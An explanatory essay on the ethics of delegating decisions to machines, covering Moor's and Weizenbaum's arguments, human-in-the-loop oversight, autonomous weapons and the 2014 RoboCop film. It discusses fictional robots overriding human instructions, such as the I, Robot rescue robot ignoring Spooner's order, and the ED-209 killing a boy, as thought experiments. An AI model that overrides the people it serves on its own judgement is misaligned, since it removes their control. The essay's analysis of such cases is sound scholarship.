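# Should robots make decisions that humans once made? The ethics of delegating judgement to machines

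## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

To delegate a decision is to give someone or something else the power to settle a matter one would otherwise settle oneself. People have always delegated to other people, as a minister does to a civil servant or a patient to a surgeon. They now also delegate to machines, and by 2026 this includes decisions where a mistake can deprive someone of money, liberty or life. Cars drive through traffic with nobody at the wheel. Missile-defence systems pick out incoming missiles and fire at them. Lenders use software to score and refuse applicants, welfare offices to process benefit claims, and hospitals to rank which patients need attention first. Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists outputs of such programs, from a restaurant that matches a user's preferences to a refusal of bail or the award of a donor organ to another patient.

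By the 1970s philosophers were asking which of these transfers are acceptable, and governments have been meeting in Geneva for over a decade to discuss weapons that select their own targets, as Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A fair amount of the disagreement arises because engineers, lawyers and philosophers use "decide", "autonomous" and "in the loop" to mean different things, so an argument that is sound on one meaning can fail on another.

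### Ability and power

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguished two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, to decide is only to select an option. Someone who picks a card for a magician decides in this sense, and needs no reason for choosing that card. In the broad sense, deciding includes finding out what the options are, evaluating them, and selecting one because of that evaluation.

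A sceptic could grant machines the narrow sense and refuse them the broad one. A tossed coin selects, after all, and nobody supposes that the coin has looked into the matter. Moor replied with a draughts program that the computer scientist Arthur Samuel had written. Following every line of play to its end would have taken some 10²¹ centuries, so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Each score came from a formula whose terms stood for features of the board, with a weight on each term. The program played many games, sometimes against itself, adjusted the weights and tried out new features, and in time it beat a champion. It found the available moves, evaluated them and selected one on that basis, which is all the broad sense requires. Nor did Moor accept that real deciding has to be conscious. People choose their clothes, or steer through heavy traffic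 while thinking about something else, and they have still decided. (Whether a machine can also *judge*, in a case that no rule settles, is a further question, over which he disagreed with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum.)

Another objection is that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Moor thought this confused the ability to decide with the power to decide. Ability is competence at the work, while power is having the position and authority to make a selection count. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. The electorate uses a president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Likewise, a computer can make decisions even though people use it to do so.

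Delegating a decision means handing over power, which is distinct from ability. A chess engine running in a locked room may find better moves than either player, but it has no effect on their game. Two football captains who agree to abide by a coin toss give power to an object with no ability. Once a bank decides to refuse everyone its program rejects, an applicant's loan depends on the program's output and no longer on a loan officer's judgement, even if the officer might have judged more wisely. This supports Moor's claim that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control". The bank can take the power back, but until it does, improving the program only improves its decisions and does not reduce its control over them.

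### One decision in five steps

Power over a decision can pass to a machine in parts. A police officer who faces a person holding a dark object, for example, has to decide whether to shoot. She must perceive what the object is, predict what the person will do with it, and weigh the wrong of killing someone harmless against the wrong of letting a gunman kill a bystander. Then she chooses whether to fire, wait, shout a warning or take cover, and finally she acts.

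Engineers have long divided tasks in this way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) named four functions that a designer can automate separately and to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. The five steps here follow theirs, but separate weighing values from choosing, because one party may do the weighing and another the choosing. Armed forces divide the task further, into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Lundgren and Wood argue that it matters a great deal which of these steps a machine performs. They worry much less about a machine that tracks a target a soldier has already identified than about one that finds the target and leaves the tracking to a soldier.

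Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from a company called Omnilert to scan camera footage for firearms. On 20 October 2025, it flagged a sixteen-year-old's bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School as a gun. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. The principal still reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police surrounded a group of students with guns drawn and detained four of them. Some of the students later sued, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* relays the lawsuit's claim that police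 received a screenshot from the alert. The schools had delegated perception to the software but left the decisions to people. The software's mistake still shaped what the officers believed they were responding to, because the screenshot reached them without the cancellation.

In 2016, Dallas police used a robot to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper, killing him. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, report that this was the first time police killed a suspect with a robot. Officers made the decision to kill him and delegated only the act to the machine.

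People already commonly use software to make predictions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) give the example of a judge who receives a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending but must still decide on parole or a sentence.

Weighing values is the hardest step to spot from outside, because a single number can reflect the whole judgement. Suppose software estimates a probability *p* that the person with the dark object is about to kill someone, and that killing a harmless person counts as *r* times as bad as failing to stop a killer. The expected harm of firing is (1 − *p*) × *r*, and the expected harm of holding fire is *p*. Firing does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than *r*/(1 + *r*). This threshold is 90 per cent if *r* is 9 and 50 per cent if *r* is 1. Real officers do not reason like this, and the calculation leaves out warnings, cover and the law.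 But anyone who builds a machine to make the choice has to set a threshold, and whoever sets it has weighed one life against another, perhaps in an office years earlier and perhaps without seeing it that way.

In another case, the machine does everything except the last step. The officer sits at a screen, cannot see the street, and has orders to press a button whenever the word "threat" appears. When she presses it, the log records that a human fired, but she did none of the perceiving, predicting or weighing. At most she decided in Moor's narrow sense. In the broad sense, the software and the people who set its threshold made the decision.

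A person who reviews a machine's output can keep its errors from causing harm. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical recognition program that alerts the security services to an unarmed person it has mistaken for a threat. Someone reviews the video, sees no weapon, and nothing more happens. In a weapon that attacks whatever the program flags, the same error would lead to a shooting, possibly beyond radio range, where nobody could call it off. In many real arrangements, a person has some part in the decision but less control than this reviewer. A middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after software mistook a clarinet for a gun, although the vendor employs analysts to confirm each detection before anyone alerts the school or the police. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged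 a clarinet* (Jacobs) concludes that this human check apparently failed.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for these arrangements comes from control engineering. In a control loop, a sensor takes a reading, a controller responds to it, an actuator carries out the response, and the effect shows up in the next reading. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the "human in the loop" to a diagram in which Thomas Sheridan, one of the engineers behind the four functions above, and his colleagues added a person to such a loop.

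A person is *in the loop* if the machine cannot act until she approves. She is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. She is *out of the loop* if it acts without her approval or supervision. Baum and Laux describe a car that can illustrate all three. It asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so for lane changes she is in the loop. It picks a new route around traffic by itself, but she can override it, so for routing she is on the loop. In an emergency it brakes faster than anyone could react, so for emergency braking she is out of the loop.

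Whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends in practice on what happens when they do nothing. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate that blocks the process until it is opened, and the person on the loop to a switch that can stop a process already running. They find the same distinction in Parasuraman and colleagues' scale of automation. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The scale has only a small step in machine authority between these levels, but if the officer is distracted, the person with the dark object is shot at the second level and not at the first.

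The labels apply to a step or a function, and the car shows that applying one to a whole machine would be misleading. They also describe only the moment of action. The driver who is out of the loop when the brakes engage may have set the brakes' sensitivity the week before, and some writers add a position *over the loop* for people who, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, set the objectives and review performance in aggregate. Most importantly, the labels describe a person's position but not how much she controls, so the officer who presses the button whenever a word appears still counts as in the loop. *Humanwashing* complains that placing a human in, on or next to the loop does little to convey what is actually happening.

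### Rules, learning and autonomy

Machines also differ in how they get their method of deciding. Some follow rules that a person wrote. Moor discusses MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that advised doctors on antibiotics using more than 200 rules, each pairing a set of conditions with a conclusion. Doctors could ask MYCIN how it had reached its advice and get the relevant rules in reply. Other systems learn from examples that their makers supply, adjusting their internal weights, much as Samuel's draughts program did, until their outputs fit the examples well enough. The neural networks now in wide use have so many weights that, as Müller says, even the programmer does not really know which patterns the system has picked up, and engineers call such a system opaque.

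An official who hands benefit claims to a written rule can read the rule first and object to it. If she hands them to a learned system instead, she can test it on past claims, but she cannot read what she is agreeing to, and possibly nobody ever chose it. Most learned systems stop learning before they go into service. Those that keep learning in use are a harder case because they may change after testing, and Lundgren and Wood think a weapon of this kind almost certainly could not pass the legal review that new weapons require.

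Learning and autonomy can each exist without the other. An autonomous system carries out a task, including the choices within it, without human input at the time. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so an autonomous weapon may have a person on the loop. Lundgren and Wood observe that even a landmine, which has one mechanical rule and no computer, meets this definition. The program that mistook the crisps for a gun can only send an alert, so it is not autonomous in the most important respect.

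Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean the capacity of persons to govern themselves by their own reasons, which makes it fair to hold them responsible. Müller calls this the stronger notion. The technical notion comes in degrees, and a machine can have a good deal of technical autonomy without being responsible for anything. Confusing the two has affected policy. British military doctrine in 2017 defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which is far more than the technical notion requires. It then stated that the United Kingdom possessed no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood remark that the definition appears to have been built to make that statement possible. The Ministry of Defence has since softened the definition.

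Some philosophers will not say that machines decide, because machines lack the autonomy of persons. Lundgren and Wood hold that machines only ever "execute processes", and Wood and Rebera agree. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) adds the political reason that treating a weapon as an agent obscures the people who authorised it. Moor worried instead that refusing the word would lead people to underestimate how much control they were giving away. He never supposed that using it excused anyone, since in his view a computer can cause an outcome but bears no legal or moral responsibility for it. The two camps therefore agree on most of the facts and differ over whether "decide" implies that the decider can answer for the result. Moor's usage makes it easier to describe what has been delegated, provided the speaker also names who delegated it. His own example shows how the word can mislead otherwise.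 A company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent lay-off, when managers had decided to cut, how deeply, and by what criterion, and the computer had only worked out which fifth of the workforce had the least seniority.

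## How the RoboCop remake puts the question

In José Padilha's film *RoboCop* (2014), the robot manufacturer OmniCorp credits a man with decisions that a computer makes. This reverses Moor's example, in which a spokesman credited a computer with a decision that managers had made.

The film remakes Paul Verhoeven's 1987 satire and is set in 2028. OmniCorp's armed robots patrol foreign cities for the US military, but a law called the Dreyfus Act keeps them off American streets. Raymond Sellars, who runs the company, wants the American market. *'RoboCop' hits the right messages*, a review by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which is a coalition that wants to ban autonomous weapons, puts that market's potential value at $600 billion. To enter it, Sellars needs a machine that voters will accept as a person. When a car bomb nearly kills Alex Murphy, a Detroit detective, OmniCorp's scientist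 Dennett Norton builds a robot body around little more than Murphy's head, heart, lungs and one hand. Crime falls, public opinion shifts, and the Senate votes to repeal the Act. The President vetoes the repeal only after Murphy has killed Sellars and Norton has testified about his own part.

Several scenes work as thought experiments, because each changes one feature of an ordinary decision about force and leaves most of the others alone.

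### Robots that work as designed

The film opens with a television broadcast from occupied Tehran where, according to the Press Herald, residents must let OmniCorp's robots scan their retinas or be killed. After his father is killed, a boy comes out holding a kitchen knife. An ED-209, a two-legged robot built like a small tank, classes his intention as revenge and shoots him dead. A US general still defends the machines as invaluable.

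The software in Baltimore County mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. The ED-209's perception and prediction are both roughly right, since the boy does have a knife and probably does want revenge. Its error is in how it weighs the threat against his life. Mind Matters' *Does a Lack of Empathy Make You More Efficient?* (2024) points out that he could not have hurt the robot. A soldier who shoots a man with a knife can argue that he would otherwise have died, but that defence does not apply to a robot, because it is not alive.

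In the earlier calculation for the officer and the dark object, the expected harm of holding fire was *p*, the probability of an attack, because an attack would kill a bystander. In Tehran, unless the boy threatens somebody else, an attack would only scratch the armour. Even if *p* is 1, the harm of holding fire is close to zero, and a more accurate estimate of *p* would not have saved him. The scene therefore raises the narrow question of what else must be true before a machine may kill someone it has correctly identified as an attacker.

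In a similar-looking scene in Verhoeven's original, a junior executive at a boardroom demonstration points a gun at an earlier ED-209 and drops it when the robot tells him to, but the robot shoots him anyway. This is a malfunction, and nobody, including the manufacturer, thinks the robot should have fired. The lesson is to test it properly before selling it. Padilha wanted his robots to be different. "Our robots work," he said in The Verge Today's *'RoboCop' director José Padilha*, recalling that the 1987 model could not manage stairs. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots nevertheless cites both killings as signs of a technology prone to malfunction. Better engineering would prevent the boardroom killing, but if the Tehran robot did what its makers specified, better engineering would only make it do the same thing more reliably.

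Alex Proyas's *I, Robot* (2004) goes further, because its robot makes no error. Two cars are sinking in a river after a collision, and a passing robot has time to save one person. It calculates that Del Spooner, a policeman, has a 45 per cent chance of surviving and that a girl called Sarah has an 11 per cent chance. It pulls Spooner out while he shouts at it to save her. He never forgives robots for this, and insists that 11 per cent was enough and that a human being would have known it.

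If each life counts equally, the robot chose well. In a hundred such accidents, its policy would save 45 people and Spooner's would save 11. To prefer the girl, a rescuer would have to value her survival more than four times as much as his. But Spooner also has an argument that does not depend on how much a child's life is worth, which is that he had told the robot to go to her. A swimmer who tells a lifeguard to take someone else first has given up his own claim to rescue, and the robot's calculation did not take that into account. The robot's data and sensors were not at fault, so the scene raises the question of whether the choice with the best expected result is always the right one.

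### What the Dreyfus Act forbids

Padilha said in Popular Science's *You Have Already Complied* that the Act lets only conscious beings take a life, because they know from the inside what it is to be human and can understand what taking a life means. This condition depends on the decider and not on the results, so it would rule out a robot that never shot an innocent person but not a reckless officer with poor eyesight. Anyone who supports the Act for Padilha's reason must therefore think that a decider's understanding matters even when it makes no difference to who dies.

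The Act also applies only in the United States. Padilha's reason does not explain this limit, because a robot in Tehran understands what killing means no better than one in Detroit. A political explanation is more likely. Senators answer to American voters, not to people in Tehran, and the Act's sponsor says 72 per cent of Americans will not stand for a robot pulling the trigger.

OmniCorp's lawyers complain that the Act has no loopholes, but a law based on what kind of being makes the decision lets the company comply by installing a being of the right kind. Padilha explained in Uproxx's *'Robocop' director Jose Padilha on reimagining Paul Verhoeven's 1980's captialist satire* that Sellars can get round the ban only by putting a man inside a drone and telling everyone the drone is a man.

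The Act's sponsor, Senator Hubert Dreyfus, shares his name with the Berkeley philosopher who argued that expert judgement cannot be reduced to rules. The philosopher Alva Noë, who saw the film with his colleague Dreyfus, calls the senator an homage in Texas Public Radio's *Deconstructing the Philosophies of RoboCop* (2014), and Popular Science reports that the Act is named after the philosopher. Neither piece quotes Padilha or a screenwriter about the name. Noë also links Dennett Norton to Daniel Dennett, a philosopher far friendlier to artificial intelligence than Dreyfus. Neither Noë nor Dreyfus could think of a reason why the villain has the surname of Wilfrid Sellars, another eminent philosopher.

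### The man inside the machine

Murphy's trainer, Rick Mattox, runs him through a simulation against one of the robots. Murphy shoots as accurately as the robot but takes slightly longer. Jackie Earle Haley, who plays Mattox, says in SAMDB's *Robocop (2014) Production Notes* that Mattox thinks organic parts only add uncertainty and risk to the system. Sellars wants Murphy to be as fast as the robot.

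The value of a human officer's hesitation depends partly on how many mistaken shootings it prevents. Suppose a gunman has a probability *h* of killing a bystander in each second, and the officer takes *t* seconds longer than the robot. The delay then leads to about *h* × *t* more deaths. Suppose it also lowers the chance of shooting a harmless person by *d*, and that shooting a harmless person is *r* times as bad as failing to stop a killer. The delay is worthwhile when *d* × *r* is greater than *h* × *t*. With a 1 per cent risk per second, a two-second delay and *r* at 9, it has to cut the chance of a mistaken shooting by only about 0.22 percentage points. In the film, however, Murphy is no more accurate than the robot, so *d* is zero and the delay only puts bystanders at risk. Anyone who still wants him to hesitate needs another reason, perhaps that people deserve to have somebody hesitate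 before killing them.

Mind Matters doubts that the scores would be equal, because a robot could not tell an attacker with a gun from a hostage whose captor has pushed a gun into his hands. That is a fair objection to the film's assumptions, but the question about hesitation still arises wherever a machine does match a person's accuracy. The review's stronger point is that Sellars did not need Murphy to be as fast as the robots. He wanted a man in a metal suit to satisfy the law, and could have defended the extra moment as a result of having a conscience on patrol. Once he compares Murphy with the robots on speed, the human part looks like a defect.

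Norton closes the gap with software. When Murphy's visor comes down in a fight, the program takes control and sends signals to his brain that make him believe each shot was his own idea. Padilha says Murphy is "just along for the ride" (Den of Geek, *Jose Padilha interview*). The officer who fires whenever the word "threat" appears on her screen can at least notice that she is deciding very little, but Murphy cannot, because the software also produces his feeling of deciding. The scene raises the question of whether sincerely feeling that you are deciding means that you are. On Moor's account, Murphy is not deciding, since the software does the evaluating and selecting. He also did not decide to fire if the gun would have fired even had he thought the shot was wrong.

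This exposes a weakness in the Act, at least as Padilha describes it. Murphy is conscious, he knows what it is like to be human, and his hand holds the gun. To fulfil its own rationale, the law would also have to require that the conscious person's understanding could change what happens.

Padilha thinks the scene also bears on human free will. He told Den of Geek that the standard view among philosophers is that nobody has free will, so they think everyone is like Murphy with his visor down. This is an overstatement, since many philosophers are compatibilists, who hold that a choice can have physical causes and still be free if it comes from the person's own reasons. Murphy differs from an ordinary officer on either view. Her reasons, whatever caused them, cause her to fire, whereas the program causes both Murphy's shot and his belief that he had a reason for it.

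Charles Higgins, a neuroscientist consulted by Popular Science, said that experimenters can already steer rats by stimulating pleasure centres in their brains when they turn the right way. He thought the same could be done to a person, though it would be completely unethical. The rat's case is milder than Murphy's because the stimulation changes what the animal wants, while Norton's program bypasses Murphy's wants entirely. Besson (2017), in *Man Made and Remade*, a scholarly comparison of the two films, finds it striking that the remake makes so little of this premise. Nobody in the film establishes which shots Murphy himself decided to fire.

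Just before his public unveiling, OmniCorp and the police load the city's criminal records into Murphy's brain. He sees footage of his own attempted murder and has a seizure, so Norton cuts Murphy's dopamine to almost nothing. Murphy walks out without expression, recognises a wanted man in the crowd and arrests him. Detroit's crime rate drops over the following weeks. Murphy still had feelings when the visor was down and he had no control, but now he has none, and the police work goes better than ever. The question is whether an officer who feels nothing lacks something that policing requires, even when his arrests are sound.

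The scene is a poor test of this point because too much changes at once. Software helps Murphy find his suspects, so his success is weak evidence of how well an unfeeling person would judge. Norton has also altered Murphy's brain without asking him, and Sellars keeps him from his wife and son. Much of an audience's unease is about how Murphy is treated, and a factory-built robot would have no family to lose. Grantland's *All Man, All Machine, All Cop* also objects to the science. Dopamine has more to do with reward than with emotion, and a person short of it is more likely to get restless legs than to stop feeling emotion.

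In the last of these scenes, Sellars holds Murphy's family at gunpoint on a rooftop and tells Murphy that his programming will not let him harm a senior OmniCorp executive. Murphy's accuracy and feelings are intact by this stage, but the people who wrote his rules have exempted themselves. Ordinary trials would not have revealed this, because a tester could run ten thousand street arrests without an executive ever being a suspect. The scene raises the questions of who may write a machine's rules and how anyone else would find out what they are.

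Murphy overcomes the block by force of will and shoots Sellars. In the 1987 film, a similar secret directive protects an executive until the company's chairman sacks him on the spot. An ordinary robot could have fired after the sacking, but it could not have overridden the block on Sellars's roof. The remake's ending therefore favours keeping a person inside the machine, but only because the writers let Murphy overcome software that he had been unable to overcome until then. Digital Trends complained in its review that the film settles its moral questions with a gun.

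### Who answers and who is spared

In interviews, Padilha repeatedly raised the question of blame. He told Daswani, in *Jose Padilha confronts automated death-dealing in his RoboCop remake*, that a court can try and punish a policeman in Rio de Janeiro who kills a child by mistake, but that punishing a robot makes no sense, so "accountability becomes fuzzy". He wondered whether the fault would lie with whoever deployed the robot, whoever built it or whoever wrote its software, and asked the same about a self-driving car that runs someone over.

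Any of those listed might be responsible. To show that there is a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly answer for the harm, one would also have to argue that each of them has a good excuse. Sellars has found an easier way to deal with the uncertainty about whom to blame. Joel Kinnaman, who plays Murphy, explains in the production notes that OmniCorp wants a man inside the machine making the decisions so that the company will not be liable when something goes wrong. With the subroutine running, Murphy would take the blame for shots he did not choose.

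Gary Oldman, who plays the repentant Norton, disagreed with his director, Padilha. In an interview quoted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, he said that if a country is going to put boots on the ground, they might as well be robotic boots. War already brings civilian deaths and human error, so if robots could save American lives, he supposed he was for them. Padilha did not think this foolish. He meant Sellars to make total sense when he says that robots do not tire, take bribes or hold prejudices (though a system trained on prejudiced examples can reproduce the prejudice).

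Oldman's argument assumes that robots would kill no more of the wrong people than soldiers do, and also that a country would fight the same wars with robots as without them. Padilha disputes the second assumption. The United States left Vietnam because its soldiers were dying, he said, and he asked what would have happened had robots been there in their place. (He worries too that a robot, unlike a policeman, cannot refuse an order.)

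Even if both assumptions hold, Oldman has only made a case for keeping soldiers off the battlefield, which a remotely piloted drone already does while a person decides when to fire. To justify letting software decide, he would also need, for example, evidence that it decides better, or that a pilot's radio link is too slow or too easy to jam. The film makes this gap in the argument easy to miss. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots observes that the film sometimes fails to distinguish remote-controlled drones from fully autonomous weapons, and Gizmodo's *Did the new RoboCop movie just replace robots with drones?* treated it as a film about drone warfare. Padilha knew the difference and explained it to Oldman and Keaton, who plays Sellars, in a joint interview.

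One way to separate the two issues is to imagine the Tehran scene with a pilot in another country who watches through the ED-209's cameras and shoots the boy. Most of what is disturbing would remain, including the occupation, the compulsory scans and the killing of a child by a machine he could not have damaged. Anything that seems worse in the film's version comes from delegating the decision to the machine. A viewer who finds the film's version no worse is objecting to the occupation or to the rules for opening fire, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not address that objection.

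### Whether the film is a good guide

Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, thought the story showed how to get robot ethics completely wrong. According to ASU News' *What can 'RoboCop' teach us about robot ethics?*, he argued that OmniCorp's robots routinely break five principles that a British group drew up in 2010 and 2011 under the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Winfield gives the wording in *Draft ethical principles of robotics*. Nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy. Robots are products, so their makers should assure their safety and security. A robot should not deceive vulnerable users, and people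 should be able to tell that it is a machine. Finally, it should be clear which person is legally responsible for it.

OmniCorp does badly on nearly all of these. It presents a machine to the public as a man in command of himself, and it put the man there to avoid liability. Its executives are beyond the reach of the law that Murphy enforces. Its security is poor, since Murphy turns the company's own ED-209s on Sellars's guards. The principle about killing makes an exception for national security, so the robots could pass in Tehran but fail in Detroit, which is the same distinction that the Dreyfus Act makes.

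Brundage's approach shifts attention from Murphy to the people around him. If robots are never responsible agents, it hardly matters whether the man or the machine wins inside Murphy's head, and Sellars, Norton and the politicians who helped them are responsible for the wrongs in the story. Noë comes close to this when he suggests that the film's real subject may be corporate capitalism. But the EPSRC principles do not settle the film's question of whether a police robot should be allowed to decide when to shoot, even if a company makes it safe and lawful, labels it clearly as a machine and names the person responsible for it. Bryson, who helped write the principles, discussed them in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) and added in 2023 that she now prefers the OECD's 2019 principles for AI, which she regards as much the same five with improvements.

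Another worry is that a vivid story persuades people when an argument should. Writers on real policy do draw on these films. The 2012 essay *Moral Machines* says that anyone who has seen the start of *RoboCop* knows why people have misgivings about robot soldiers and police, and an opinion piece in The Hill concludes from the fight between RoboCop and ED-209 that there must be a human in the loop.

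Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describe on Good Authority a survey experiment they ran to test whether science fiction influences opinion in this way. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits that included several with killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would already be on their minds, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots" in the questions.

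The label made no difference, and across the whole sample neither did being reminded of the films. Only the most committed science fiction fans were more likely to oppose the weapons, and more strongly so if the film questions came first. Their greater opposition overall is weak evidence that films change minds, because they chose what to watch and may differ from other people in many ways. The effect of question order is better evidence, since the researchers controlled it, though it concerns a small group. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

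Fiction can still change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but, contrary to conventional wisdom, did not lower their trust in politics.

Attitudes to autonomous weapons shift with the way politicians and others present them. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), by Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied to Carpenter's earlier work. Horowitz agreed that Americans oppose the weapons in principle, but found that support rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. Public opinion in the film changes in much the same way. The 72 per cent change their minds when crime in Detroit goes down, though nobody has persuaded them that a robot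 understands what killing means.

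## What judgement is and whether a machine can have it

Judgement is weighing the particulars of a case that no rule settles, and being able to give reasons for the result. It is usually mixed with simpler kinds of work. Suppose a claimant misses an appointment at a benefits office. The official follows a rule when she looks up the penalty, which is two weeks' payment unless he had one of the good causes on a list. She calculates when she works out the amount. She predicts when she estimates how likely he is to miss the next appointment, and in time she will find out whether she was right. Then he explains that he was sitting with a dying neighbour who had nobody else. The list includes illness and family funerals but not caring for a neighbour. The official has to use judgement to decide whether this is the kind of reason the list was meant to cover. She should be able to explain her answer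 to another claimant who lost his money because a late bus made him miss his appointment.

Adding neighbours to the list would settle this case but not the next unusual one. Kant pointed out that more rules cannot remove the need for judgement, because somebody still has to see that a rule applies, and a further rule about when to apply it raises the same problem. Machines can follow rules, calculate and predict, but people dispute whether they can do what the official does with the neighbour.

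### Weizenbaum's argument and Moor's reply

In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements back into questions. He was startled by how quickly people confided in it. He had fled Nazi Germany with his family at thirteen, and the conduct of German academics under Hitler weighed on him when he looked at his own colleagues. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts that he took up Hannah Arendt's complaint that American policymakers "did not judge; they calculated". His 1976 book is titled *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*.

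He refused to call a computer's decision a judgement because it was a logical process with only one possible outcome. This is a poor test. A judge who would always rule the same way on the same facts is still judging, and today's language models often pick their words partly at random, which gives them varied answers but no judgement. His better argument is in a passage that Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes at length. With its background assumption filled in, it goes like this:

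1. Some tasks, such as deciding a court case or assessing a psychiatric patient, demand wisdom.
2. People become wise by living human lives among other people.
3. Computers do not live such lives, and nobody knows another way to make them wise.
4. Nobody should give a task that demands wisdom to something that lacks it.
5. So nobody should give these tasks to computers, even if they sometimes reach the correct answer.

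Weizenbaum wavered over whether the conclusion was permanent. He wrote that computers would reach their answers "always and necessarily" on bases that no human being should accept, which would make it permanent. A few lines later he wrote only that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", which leaves open that somebody may learn how to make them wise.

Moor argued against the permanent version of this objection. Weizenbaum saw the computer as an outsider to human affairs, like a foreigner in an unfamiliar culture. Moor replied that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence, since an informed outsider can decide well. A visiting physician may treat patients better than anyone in the community, and a program that never has an infection may still be good at choosing antibiotics. He also found the word "bases" ambiguous when applied to a computer's decisions.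 If it means the computer's inner workings, almost any computer resembles a person under one description and differs under another. If it means the justifications a computer can offer, they need not be bad. A computer might one day support its rulings with detailed precedents or "a superb philosophical theory of justice".

We should therefore test how well a computer decides, and the right test depends on the kind of decision. Under what Moor called *clear standards*, anyone can tell whether a decision, or a series of decisions, was correct. A bettor's horse either wins or loses, so her record matters much more than whether she can explain her picks. Under *fuzzy standards*, at least some decisions can't be clearly classified as correct or incorrect. Nobody can count how many correct grades a professor has given, but a colleague can examine his reasons for particular grades. The record is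 the main evidence under clear standards, and justifications matter more as the standards get fuzzier.

Most decisions lie somewhere in between. Specialists found the therapy recommended by MYCIN, the medical program, acceptable in 75 per cent of cases, but specialists also disagree with one another about treatment, so the figure is not an exact measure of how often the program was right. A doctor could use the rules it cited to check its advice without knowing its overall record.

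Moor's reply succeeds against Weizenbaum's "always and necessarily". It is weaker against his other claim, that the issues are ethical and not technological, because he had already granted that computers might get the answer right. Perhaps a defendant is owed a decision by somebody who knows what it is to be ashamed or afraid. That claim is about acting for the right reasons, so the machine's track record is irrelevant to it.

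### Whether rules can capture morality

Weizenbaum started from wisdom. Other critics have started from rules, and their argument is easier to check against what has happened in computing since.

Philosophers who hold that morality is *uncodifiable* think no list of rules, however long, identifies the right act in every case. This is less radical than it sounds. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought human affairs too complicated for any rule of conduct without exceptions. W. D. Ross thought that when duties conflict, a person can only study the situation until she forms an opinion about which duty matters more. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned the thesis against autonomous weapons. Good moral decisions in war take judgement, no set of rules can reproduce that judgement, and a weapon's software has only its rules. So the weapon will make moral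 mistakes, even when it has its facts right. (They had a separate objection, about acting for the right reasons, for the case where a machine makes no such mistakes.)

They drew on Hubert Dreyfus, who had made a broader version of the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus held that people grasp a situation as a whole and pick out what matters without working through a list of its features. He rejected the "epistemic assumption" that a computer could use formal rules to reproduce this behaviour even if people do not follow them.

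Moor agreed with Dreyfus's description of human experience. His example was that anyone who hears "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had" gets both meanings at once, with no sense of having analysed anything. But Moor denied that Dreyfus's conclusion followed. Behaviour that seems to follow no laws at one level can follow them at another, so a computer might still be able to carry out the processes that produce a flash of insight.

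Machine learning has largely supported his view on this point. Current language models can explain puns like his, though no programmer wrote rules for this. The argument from uncodifiability uses "rule" in two senses. In the premise about morality, a rule is a principle a person could state, such as "spare anyone who has surrendered", while in the premise about machines it is any step in a computation. A neural network carries out billions of multiplications and additions, and none of them is a moral principle. So morality may well be uncodifiable in the first sense, and a machine could still learn to respond to it from examples, roughly as children do.

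Wood and Rebera (2026) think that even learned systems cannot have practical judgement. They draw on Aristotle, for whom a virtuous person sees what a situation calls for and responds with fitting feelings and actions, more from habit than from rules. They also argue briefly that this capacity cannot be codified, because if it could, somebody probably would have built it into machines by now. This shows at most that nobody has codified it yet.

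Wood and Rebera's stronger argument is that no one can train a system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill, whereas a person can be stopped by something that matters without looking for it. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier who can lawfully be attacked, but miss that he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Some soldiers have held their fire in such cases, known in the literature as "naked soldier" cases.

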